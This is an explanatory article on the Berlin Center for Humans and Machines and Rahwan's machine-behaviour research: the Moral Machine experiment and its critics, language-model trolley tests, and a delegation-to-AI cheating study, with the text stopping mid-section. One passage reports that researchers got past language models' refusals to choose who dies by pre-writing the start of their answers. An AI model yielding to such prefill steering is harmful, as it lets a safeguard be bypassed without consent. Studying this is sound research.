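# The Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin and Iyad Rahwan's research on machine behaviour

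## What is the Center for Humans and Machines, and what does it mean by machine behaviour?

The Center for Humans and Machines is a research centre of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Iyad Rahwan, a Syrian-Australian computer scientist, founded it in July 2019 and directs it. Its main subject is machine behaviour, the study of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do and how people respond to them, using the concepts and experiments that psychologists, economists and biologists use to study people and animals. The Center's researchers examine how people change when machines act beside them or for them.

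Before he came to Berlin, Rahwan led the Scalable Cooperation group at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the Media Lab's *Studying the behavior of AI*. He remained a professor at MIT until June 2020, and other members of the Center had also worked there. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Humans and Machines*, a report on the Center's work from 2019 to 2023, therefore includes research they did at MIT. Two of the Center's best-known publications, the Moral Machine experiment of 2018 and the paper that named machine behaviour, came out before the Center opened.

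The Center's computer and data scientists build the systems it studies and the tools for measuring them. Psychologists, economists, political scientists, biologists and anthropologists bring experimental methods and theories of human behaviour, while physicists and mathematical modellers bring network science and statistics. The Center publishes mostly outside computer science conferences, since new software is seldom its aim. In *The challenges posed by the information revolution are no longer just computer* (2023), an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan compared the Center to a startup incubator, where people try many ideas and someone has the authority to drop the failures quickly.

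The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Research Areas & Projects* lists the Center's current themes as questions: what risks arise when people interact with intelligent machines, what makes people and machines cooperate, how AI changes relations between people, how to govern AI and be governed by it, how machines affect jobs and organisations, how AI will speed up cultural evolution, and what a "human-centered" digital transition would look like.

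Besides machine behaviour, two ideas guide the Center's choice of projects. One is science fiction science, which means running experiments on technologies that do not exist yet. The other is superminds, a term from a 2018 book by Thomas Malone for groups of people and AI systems that think and build institutions together. In its earlier report, the Center predicted that competition between superminds would determine the future, whereas the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Guiding Concepts* now refers to "evolutionary dynamics" among them.

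### The case for a new field

In Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan traced the idea of machine behaviour to an afternoon in October 2017, when he and Manuel Cebrian, a Media Lab colleague, sat in Harvard Yard trying to describe the kind of research they did. Rahwan was friends with Iain Couzin, who studies animal behaviour, and wondered why Couzin wasn't also studying online bots. Eighteen months later, the three of them wrote a review article in *Nature* with 20 others, including economists, anthropologists, roboticists and researchers from Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

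In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) started from the fact that most of the people studying the behaviour of AI systems had built those systems. Builders test how well a system does its task, such as whether an image classifier labels pictures correctly or a self-driving car finds its way in the rain. Nautilus' *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, an essay making the same case, grants that such tests are extremely useful for progress in AI because they let engineers compare algorithms on criteria that everyone accepts. But a system can pass them all and still affect society in ways the tests don't measure.

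Rahwan gave Quanta Magazine a hypothetical example in which driverless cars have eliminated 90% of fatal accidents, but one manufacturer's cars kill far fewer passengers than other cars do and twice as many pedestrians. Certifying each car against a performance benchmark would not reveal this difference. An economist with good accident data could find it without knowing anything about the engineering.

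"Machine behaviour" also points out that computer scientists rarely learn how to design experiments on populations, draw samples, or infer causes from observational data. Behavioural scientists do learn these things, but few can judge whether an AI technique suits a problem or describe an algorithm's properties mathematically.

Reading the source code cannot replace studying how a machine behaves. Companies keep the code and data of the most widely used algorithms secret, so outsiders often see only the inputs and outputs. Systems that learn from data are hard to interpret even for the people who made them, and some behaviour arises only when a system interacts with people and other systems. Rahwan compares a washing machine, whose malfunctions an engineer can largely list in advance, with a bot that merely repeats other people's posts. The bot may follow a single rule, yet nobody can predict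 from that rule how it will affect a public argument.

Rahwan and colleagues sorted research on machine behaviour into three scales. The smallest is a single machine. Researchers can compare how one system behaves under different conditions, for instance by giving a program that predicts reoffending some data unlike its training data, or compare several systems under the same condition, for instance by placing identical advertisements on different platforms. The second scale is groups of machines. Trading programs, for example, respond to one another faster than human traders can, and their interaction has produced flash crashes, which are sudden price falls that no designer intended. The largest scale covers machines and people together, where people's choices train an algorithm whose output then influences their next choices. Rahwan and colleagues considered these mixed systems among the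 most important and the hardest to study, and nearly all of the Center's themes involve such systems.

### Four questions about one algorithm

The paper's other way of sorting research comes from Niko Tinbergen, a biologist who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any animal behaviour. For a bird's song, the questions are what in the bird's body produces it (mechanism), how the young bird comes to sing it (development), how it helps birds survive and reproduce (function), and how it arose among the bird's ancestors (evolution). The first two concern how the behaviour comes about, and the last two concern why it exists. The four answers are compatible, and a full account of the song needs all of them.

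Rahwan and colleagues illustrate their scheme with trading programs, cars and websites, but it is easier to follow with a single example, such as a social media feed that shows one user more and more angry political posts.

The mechanism might be a program that estimates how likely the user is to click or comment on each available post, then sorts the posts by that estimate. Angry posts rise because this user tends to answer them. The formula is only part of the explanation, because the same program would rank posts differently if the site's users wrote calmer ones. Rahwan and his co-authors hold that a mechanism always depends on both an algorithm and its environment.

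Development concerns how the feed acquired this behaviour. Without writing any rule in favour of anger, engineers may have chosen clicks and comments as the thing to predict, trained the program on past users' records, and let it keep updating on each new choice. "Machine behaviour" describes the product recommendations of online shops in this way.

The feed's function is to keep people on the site, and this behaviour spreads because the company earns money from their attention. The paper notes that maximising engagement may narrow what people see and increase political polarisation, but that a site that doesn't do it may lose ground to its rivals or close.

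Machine behaviour partly reflects how machines evolved from earlier systems. Programmers reuse old parts, and an algorithm may use some features and ignore others because of what mattered in early successful applications. A feed might rely on clicks today because its predecessors could record them. Shared code and engineers who change employers spread such design choices between companies, while patents and privacy laws limit what developers can copy or which data they can use.

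Asking all four questions is useful because the answers lead to different fixes. Someone who looks only at the mechanism would give comments less weight in the ranking, and someone who looks at development would train the program to predict something other than clicks. But if function is the real explanation, a company that makes either change will lose money, and the problem may return until a rule applies to its competitors too.

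The comparison with biology is not meant literally, and "Machine behaviour" lists places where it fails. Most animals inherit from two parents in one event, whereas algorithms have designers with aims, and a software update can carry one "mutation" to millions of cars at once. The paper also warns against treating machines as people or animals, because machine behaviour may turn out to be unlike that of either.

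### Experiments on technologies that do not exist yet

This kind of observation is possible only once a machine exists, and by the time the machine is widely used, it may be too late to do much about it. This is the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is young, but its effects become known only after habits and institutions have grown up around it and made it hard to change. Social media is the usual example. In *The science fiction science method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) ask readers to imagine that psychologists had run experiments on simulated social networks before any real ones existed, and had noticed people comparing themselves with more successful users or dwelling on moral outrage.

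Azim Shariff, a psychologist in Vancouver, and Jean-François Bonnefon, a behavioural scientist in Toulouse, have worked with Rahwan since his MIT years. The three note that forecasters already study future technologies, mostly by organising expert opinions, and that ethicists study them through argument and case studies. Controlled experiments are much rarer. They use the term "science fiction science" for experiments that simulate a future technology and measure how participants behave.

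Such a study starts with a technology that seems likely to arrive and a question about how people will treat it. The researchers create two or more versions of the future that differ in one respect, such as a design feature or a law, assign participants to them, and compare what the participants think and do. In their early work on driverless cars, the three authors assigned people to different hypothetical regulations and recorded whether they supported a government that imposed them and whether they meant to buy such a car. The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare when someone must die, is part of the same line of work. The authors call answers like these behavioural measures, though people who say they intend to buy a car may not buy one.

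The simulation can be cheap or very elaborate. The simplest kind is a written description, and participants must fill in the gaps, perhaps from films they have seen. A mock-up of an app gives them more detail. In one study, by Longoni and Cian, participants used an app that offered the recommendations of an AI master chocolatier. Researchers have also put people inside virtual driverless cars, and have had hidden humans play chatbots or robot bosses more capable than any that existed. The most expensive simulations are purpose-built habitats in which volunteers live as if on Mars.

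The Center has sometimes used the term more broadly. In its Max Planck Institute for Human Development report, it says the approach may also require researchers to invent a technology or push an existing one to its limits, citing an early attempt to mobilise large numbers of people quickly through social media. Such work is closer to a demonstration than a controlled experiment, and the 2025 definition does not include it.

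Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments on future technology can go wrong. An ordinary laboratory study is valid if people behave the same way outside the laboratory, but these experiments concern a world that does not exist yet and may never exist. First, participants may misjudge how they would act, since people predict their own feelings badly even in familiar situations. Second, the researchers may picture the wrong technology. Twenty years ago, for example, surveys asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds, but the technology developed in other directions. Third, society may change in the meantime, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. Better simulations help only with the first problem, and a vivid scenario can also lead participants to give the responses suggested by the experimenters'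 own vision of the future.

The paper's only safeguard against the other dangers is a careful choice of topic. It recommends technologies that have reached at least level 4 on NASA's nine-level scale of technological readiness, the stage of a small working prototype. Their effects should appear quickly enough to show up in an experiment and should be moderate in size, like those of credit cards or in vitro fertilisation. So researchers could ask whether future parents would accept choosing an embryo's traits, but could hardly measure the stigma that might attach to unchosen traits generations later. The paper's example of a hopeless topic comes from Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which free supersonic flying cars bring about the collapse of nation states. The effects of AI as a whole would also be too large, so the paper recommends studying narrower pieces of it, such as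 self-driving cars or automated medical triage.

These rules limit the method's promised benefit. A technology with a prototype and a market in sight already has investors and engineers committed to a design, so the experiments are most believable when the technology has already become harder to change. By 2015, for example, a year before the authors' first published studies of driverless cars, several American states were allowing tests of them on public roads. The authors say that the research on cars has since informed policy recommendations and legislation, but they admit that the influence of such work is hard to trace because companies seldom reveal how they use behavioural research. They also say it is not yet known how well the simulations predict real conduct. Waymo's driverless taxis have been running in San Francisco since 2024 or earlier, so researchers could now check at least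 some of the forecasts about cars.

### Objections

The complaint that machine behaviour is a new label for old work is partly justified. Cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, was already the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and the 2019 paper opens with Herbert Simon's proposal, made fifty years earlier, for a science of artificial things. Rahwan largely conceded the point to Quanta Magazine, saying that he and his co-authors had labelled a field more than invented one. He said the label was useful for making it acceptable for economists and psychologists to treat machines as a serious subject.

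Others have proposed placing similar research within existing disciplines. Lanovaz (2022), in *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*, agrees that engineering alone cannot explain what machines do, but wants the subject to become a fifth domain of behaviour analysis, the school of psychology that explains conduct by its relation to the environment. The new domain would use that school's vocabulary and philosophical assumptions. This proposal differs from Rahwan's mainly over which discipline the work should belong to.

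Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, objects to talk of machine agency on moral grounds. According to Rahwan, she thinks it lets the people behind a machine escape responsibility for what they have done. He replied that "behaviour" does not imply free will, since biologists use the word for ants and single-celled organisms. The 2019 paper compares a machine to a dog that bites a passer-by. The owner is responsible for the bite, but knowing when dogs bite is still useful. This answers the objection as far as the science is concerned, but the paper has no evidence on whether the public will keep the distinction between behaviour and responsibility in mind when it hears machines called "actors".

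Another concern is that watching a system from outside reveals little about it. Two programs can give the same answers in every test for different reasons, then behave differently in a situation that nobody tested. Rahwan invited this criticism when he said in the interview that the observable characteristics of machines matter more than the unobservable ones. He and his colleagues are more careful in the paper, where mechanism is one of the four questions. They say that answering it will take continued work on interpretability, the effort to understand the inner workings of learned systems. They also note that scientists can take an AI system apart more easily than they can most living things. This weakens the comparison with field biology, since ethologists often watch animals because they have no better option.

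Some interpretability researchers have taken up the four questions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites the 2019 paper and adapts the questions to interpretability, to cover internal mechanisms, training methods, commercial incentives and purpose. On this reading, behavioural and interpretability research depend on each other, because behavioural tests find patterns worth explaining, while inspecting the system can show whether those patterns are likely to hold elsewhere.

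### The field in 2026

The 2019 paper took its examples from trading programs, news feeds and driverless cars. Researchers in the field have since turned to generative AI, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Center held its second Machine+Behavior Conference on 18 and 19 May 2026 at Harnack House in Berlin, two years after the first (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Conferences*). The call for posters covered work on the social and behavioural impact of AI, with a special focus on generative AI, and was open to methods from behavioural science, economics, complexity science and the study of cultural evolution. Rahwan, Bonnefon and Shariff, who named the field, chaired the conference.

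Machine behaviour was meant to gather scattered researchers under one label, but the approach has spread further than the name, and the field now has at least three labels. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) proposes a research agenda with three parts: assessing how AI behaves, using AI as a tool for new kinds of inquiry, and studying how people and AI interact. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) calls the study of AI agents as "behavioral entities situated in context" a new paradigm. This is close to what Rahwan and his co-authors had asked for six years earlier.

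The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the 2019 paper as the starting point for its chapter on behaviour. The chapter teaches students how to study strategic thinking, moral reasoning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) in language models, and it describes studying behaviour as a complement to inspecting a model's internals. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) also draws on Tinbergen's essay on the aims of ethology and on Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes.

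Language models have also become a problem for the experiments themselves. *Machine Behavior*, Rahwan's list of his writings on the subject, includes a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications* by Rilla, Werner, Yakura, Rahwan and Nussberger on the "pollution" of online behavioural research by language models. Researchers who recruit participants online can no longer assume that a typed answer comes from a person. This is a problem for the Center because it compares how people and machines behave and finds many of its human subjects online.

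## What did the Moral Machine find, and what can its answers be used for?

Before the Moral Machine, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. They asked roughly 1,900 people in the United States what a driverless car should do when it can save pedestrians only by killing its passenger. In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives at stake.

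In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a relative and then rated how likely they were to buy each of two kinds of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers, and 19 for a car that minimised deaths and would therefore sacrifice both the participant and the relative. Participants still rated the second car's behaviour as more moral.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. Each person is safest if their own car puts its passengers first and the cars they meet as a pedestrian minimise total deaths. But if everyone buys a car that puts its passengers first, more people die in total.

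Governments often solve such problems by law, for example by requiring vaccinations for schoolchildren. But in the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car fell from 59 without regulation to 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that driverless cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents, so a law that deterred buyers might cause more deaths than it prevented. They warned that these attitudes, recorded at the start of a public debate, might not last. The dilemma also depends on private buyers choosing between cars, and someone who hails a driverless taxi doesn't make that choice.

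### How the website worked

The surveys varied only one or two features of a crash at a time. Combining nine features gives millions of possible crashes, far more than an ordinary sample of participants could cover. The three authors therefore planned a website that people would visit for fun. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza built it at MIT, and it opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported that by December 2017, 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

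Each scene shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed. In one picture the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills the other group. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

A session has 13 scenes. Two scenes test each of six features: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The remaining scene is entirely random. The program also randomly varies three other features: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. This makes about 26 million possible scenes, not counting the random ones, so hardly anyone saw the same scene twice.

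Several features change at once, so the researchers couldn't tell from a single click which of them mattered to the visitor. They separated the features' effects with the average marginal component effect, a measure political scientists use in survey experiments. It is the change in the probability that visitors spare a group when one feature of the group changes, averaged over all the other features. The following table uses invented numbers to show the calculation for age, with group size as the only other feature.

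| Scene | Young group spared | Elderly group spared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person on each side | 80 of 100 times | 20 of 100 times | 0.60 |
| Five people on each side | 70 of 100 times | 30 of 100 times | 0.40 |

The average marginal component effect of being young is the mean of the two differences, 0.50. Visitors spared the young 75% of the time and the elderly 25%, and the effect is the gap between these rates, not the share of the time that visitors spared the young. The real calculation works the same way with more features, and it corrects for the website showing scenes without traffic signals more often than scenes with them.

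### What visitors chose

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect for age was 0.49, almost the same as in the invented table. Visitors also favoured people crossing legally, people of high status and, less strongly, fit people and women. The weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course, with an effect of 0.06 in Awad and colleagues' supplement, or about 53% against 47%. Among single characters, visitors most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They spared criminals less often than dogs.

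Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference. Men, for example, also preferred to spare women over men, though less strongly than women did.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their nine effects were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places under French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for women and the fit, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

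The Moral Machine's country scores make differences between countries look larger than they are. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses scores from the project's public results map, where 0 marks the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 the strongest. For sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's zero means that the preference was weaker there than in any other country on the list, but Japanese visitors may still have preferred to spare the larger group.

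These differences correlated with several social measures. People in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group, and people in collectivist cultures, which put more weight on respect for elders, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. Visitors favoured high-status characters more where incomes were more unequal, and favoured women more where women had better prospects of health and survival. Countries culturally further from the United States also tended to give answers further from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. Awad and colleagues do not claim to know what causes these patterns.

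Awad and colleagues compared the results with the rules that a German government ethics commission had proposed for automated driving in 2017, at that time the only official guidance on the subject. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, and the visitors agreed. Most visitors also wanted cars to sacrifice a few people to save many, which Rule 9 leaves open. But Rule 9 forbids any choice between victims by personal features such as age, which conflicted sharply with the visitors' preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues said that a government that refused to give children special status would have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child, but they didn't ask governments to adopt the public's preferences.

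### Trolleys and a voting rule

The website also had a "classic" mode with three older thought experiments about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one. In Bridge, the bystander must push someone in front of it. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020) analysed the answers. In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most readily in Switch and least readily in Bridge, a more uniform pattern than most of those found with the car crashes. The share of people who accepted it varied by country and was lower in places where people find it hard to replace their friends and partners.

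In another follow-up, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu, Rahwan and colleagues tried to turn the votes into a decision rule. They used the answers of 1.3 million visitors to build a statistical model of each voter's preferences, then combined these into one model of the whole electorate. For a crash that nobody voted on, the system picks the outcome this electorate would choose, so it also reproduces any prejudices the voters had.

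More recent work shows that researchers can sometimes locate such prejudices inside a model. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small neural network, trained on Moral Machine data, that predicts the human choice 77% of the time. The researchers traced its bias against criminals to one component, which a developer could in principle adjust. Someone would still have to decide, on grounds other than the votes, which of the public's preferences count as biases.

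### Tests of language models

Carmakers are exploring large language models for driving, and researchers have begun giving the models the same dilemmas in writing. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four models and found that they mostly matched the human preferences for sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but applied them more rigidly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models. GPT-4's effect for sparing humans over pets was above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for human respondents, and its effect for sparing pedestrians over passengers was 0.5, compared with 0.1. GPT-4 also slightly favoured overweight characters over fit ones, the reverse of the human preference.

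To compare whole models, the two researchers square the gap between the model's effect and the human effect for each of the nine features, add the squares and take the square root. The result is the model's distance from people, and zero would mean perfect agreement. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) measured this distance for 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The distance was roughly proportional to size to the power of −0.10, so it was about 21% smaller for a model ten times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially small ones, while newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size.

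A small distance does not necessarily mean good moral judgement. A program that obeyed Germany's Rule 9 would have an effect of zero for age, gender, fitness and status. By bin Ahmad and Takemoto's rounded figures, the human effects for these features are 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Even if the program matched people exactly on everything else, its distance would be about 0.62. The best version of GPT-4, the closest of the 52 models, had a distance of 0.6. On this scale, a model that doesn't discriminate does no better than one that discriminates somewhat differently from people.

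Some models may also lack stable preferences to measure. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's first experiment with a small Llama 2 model and got almost identical results. But when they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's preferences reversed. Every model they tested was sensitive to such small changes, and they concluded that the earlier findings could not be upheld. Takemoto's 2026 study covers many larger models, but it used the same prompts for all of them, so it doesn't answer this objection.

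Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, presented every pair of options in both orders to keep the order from biasing the results. They tested 19 models in 107 languages and found that most agreed poorly with human preferences, though agreement was about as good in minor languages as in major ones. One simple way to try to improve agreement is to tell the model to answer as a person from a particular country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports that one such instruction overcorrects the answers and makes them reflect whichever person the prompt's writer had in mind.

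*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that many models at first refused to choose who should die. Jin and colleagues got around this by writing the start of the answer, so the model only had to name a group. Oh and Demberg consider a refusal a good response in principle, but the calculation leaves refusals out. The original Moral Machine website also gave human visitors no way to refuse.

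### Would people rather have equal treatment?

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this forced choice had produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They surveyed roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain, asking about one feature at a time. Half the participants had to choose which group the car should kill, while the others could also answer that it should treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80% chose equal treatment when the groups were children and the elderly. The main exception was the number of lives, where most people still wanted to save the larger group.

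Bigman and Gray also argued that if the website had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would have concluded that the public wanted cars to discriminate by race.

In their published reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two answer options mentioned killing and the third didn't, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described it just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Support was still 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for status.

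The reply also argued that visitors who wanted age-blind cars could have ignored age when they clicked, and that the effect of age would have vanished if millions had done so. But it would have vanished only if nearly everyone had ignored age. If half the visitors had ignored it and the other half had always saved the young, the effect would have been 0.50, almost exactly what the experiment found.

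The Moral Machine researchers' better evidence came from unpublished data from a part of the website where 585,531 visitors had set a slider for each feature and could leave it in the middle to show that the feature should not count. The middle was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, even though the same people had favoured high-status characters in their earlier choices. On age, most still favoured the young. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final setting, though the pattern was similar among visitors who had moved it. The two sides therefore agree that people don't want cars to choose by gender, fitness or status, but they still disagree about age.

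Later researchers have acted on the criticism. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) uses a version of the dilemma in which participants can choose a rule that treats all lives equally.

### Who voted, and on what?

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues replied that no one could recruit representative samples for nine features in so many countries. They reweighted the American answers to match census data on gender, age, income and education, and the results hardly changed except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. Reweighting can't correct for other traits that make people more likely to take part. Bigman and Gray's study is more reassuring, because their more representative samples gave much the same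 answers as the website's visitors when they had to choose. This supports the results for two Western countries, but it is little evidence about the countries where only a hundred or so people took part.

Critics also say such crashes will hardly ever happen. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that a car with four passengers would have to endanger at least four pedestrians before sacrificing the passengers could make sense. Awad and colleagues answer that nobody knows how often human drivers face such choices, and that society needs to agree on a rule however rare they are. Shariff gave Inside Science a better answer, based on what he calls the "statistical trolley problem". A car's position in its lane seems to raise no moral question on any one trip, but over millions of trips it affects whether more cyclists or more passengers die.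 Rahwan made a similar point in a 2020 talk summarised by IEAI, an institute for AI ethics in Munich.

This makes the subject important even if the dramatic crashes never occur, but it also makes the Moral Machine's data less applicable. Visitors to the website knew exactly who would die and what kind of person each victim was, whereas a car passing a cyclist exposes strangers to small risks. The website had no questions about such risks, and people who would save a child from certain death might not want cars to drive slightly closer to older pedestrians for the sake of children.

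### From preferences to policy

Philosophers have objected to consulting the public in this way. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the bioethicist John Harris argued that popular agreement with a preference gives no one moral permission to program it into a car. Jin and colleagues likewise say that the data describe people's responses and do not prescribe what machines should do. Awad and colleagues accept that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy, but they argue that the preferences are worth collecting because citizens who reject the ethics of driverless cars will not buy the cars, however sound the philosophers' reasoning.

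Under this defence, the votes are a forecast of what people will accept, but *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) had already warned against drawing early conclusions about acceptance from public surveys. The 2018 voting system is harder to defend this way because it lets the predicted majority decide who dies.

In *What does it take to design Generative AI responsibly?*, an interview that the Berlin AI institute BIFOLD published on 8 September 2026, Rahwan said that public opinion "is not automatic policy" and called this a central lesson of the Moral Machine. Measuring preferences shows what people will accept and where they will dispute a decision's legitimacy, but not what is right. The Center still studies what people will accept. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Behavioral AI Safety & Ethics* lists a project on how the dilemmas of driverless cars affect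 public trust in the cars.

In the same interview, Rahwan said the findings had entered German and European policy discussions years before cars were truly autonomous. Bonnefon chaired a European Commission expert group on the ethics of driverless vehicles. In 2020 the group recommended handling dilemmas through principles for sharing out risk. But the German commission had finished its rules more than a year before the *Nature* paper appeared. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving kept the ban on weighing human lives by personal characteristics, including age.

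## How does AI change the way people behave and learn?

The Moral Machine collected opinions about what a machine should do. To study how machines change what people do, the Center's researchers have often paid participants and recorded their choices. The work on cheating follows from "Bad machines corrupt good morals", a 2021 review by Nils Köbis (then at the Center), Bonnefon and Rahwan. The review describes four roles in which a machine might lead people to break ethical rules. A role model sets an example that people copy, an adviser recommends a course of action, a partner works with someone towards a shared gain, and a delegate acts on someone's behalf.

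As role models and advisers, machines looked no more dangerous than people. Adults seemed less inclined to conform to machines than to each other, though children were easier to influence, and in one large experiment AI-written advice had corrupted people about as much as human advice. Köbis and his co-authors worried more about machines as partners and delegates, because in those roles they let people who are already tempted profit at a distance from the victim, without having to change anyone's view of right and wrong. An online seller can set a pricing algorithm to maximise profit and never learn that it coordinates with rivals' algorithms to keep prices high. If this comes out, the seller can blame the algorithm. The three acknowledged that there was little direct evidence and called for experiments that compare people and machines in the same role.

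### Three ways to tell a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied delegation in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*. The study comprises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Köbis had by then moved to the University of Duisburg-Essen, and his co-lead author, Zoe Rahwan, works at the institute's Center for Adaptive Rationality. The researchers call the person who gives an instruction the principal, and the person or machine that carries it out the agent.

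Köbis and colleagues measured cheating with the die-roll task, which behavioural scientists have used in hundreds of studies. A participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns one US cent per point reported, whatever the die showed. In the classic version nobody else sees the roll, so researchers can detect cheating only by comparing the average report with 3.5, the expected average for a fair die. Köbis and colleagues instead showed the rolls on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest but let them check every report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

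The first experiment randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had to instruct a simple program to report the rolls for them.

| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six numbers | Every rule matched the roll | about 75% |
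| Chose one of three sets of training examples | The set in which all reports were true | about 50% |
| Set a seven-step dial between accuracy and profit | The "maximize accuracy" end | about 15% |

Participants who cheated by writing rules had to tell the program, for example, to report a two as a six. With the dial, they chose how much to gain without specifying which rolls to misreport. The dial's setting gave the program a target total between 35 and 60, and the program changed rolls at random until their sum reached the target.

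In a second experiment with 801 participants, 205 had to report the rolls themselves and the other 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half of the 596 delegated, and their honesty with each kind of instruction was almost the same as in the first experiment.

The 15% honesty rate is close to the 14% expected if people had set the dial at random, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest. But between a third and a half of the dishonest participants chose the "maximize profit" end, compared with the sixth expected by chance. The main results also held when the researchers compared average reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

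### Does vagueness lower the moral cost?

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral cost of cheating, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. A vague instruction reduces this discomfort because the person giving it never has to spell out the lie. This explanation fits the order of the groups in the table, but it fits some of the study's other results less well.

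A quarter of the people who wrote rules cheated, five times the share among those who reported for themselves, even though they had to specify every false number. The researchers had not expected this. Delegation itself seems to make cheating easier, even when the instructions can't be vague. The researchers had predicted that more people would choose to delegate when vague instructions were possible, but this did not happen. When participants wrote instructions in their own words, which could be as vague as they liked, 25% said they had asked for cheating, about the same as with rules, though outside raters put the figure at 40%. Participants' answers to questions about guilt and responsibility showed no clear pattern, so the idea that delegating makes cheating feel less wrong is still inferred from their behaviour.

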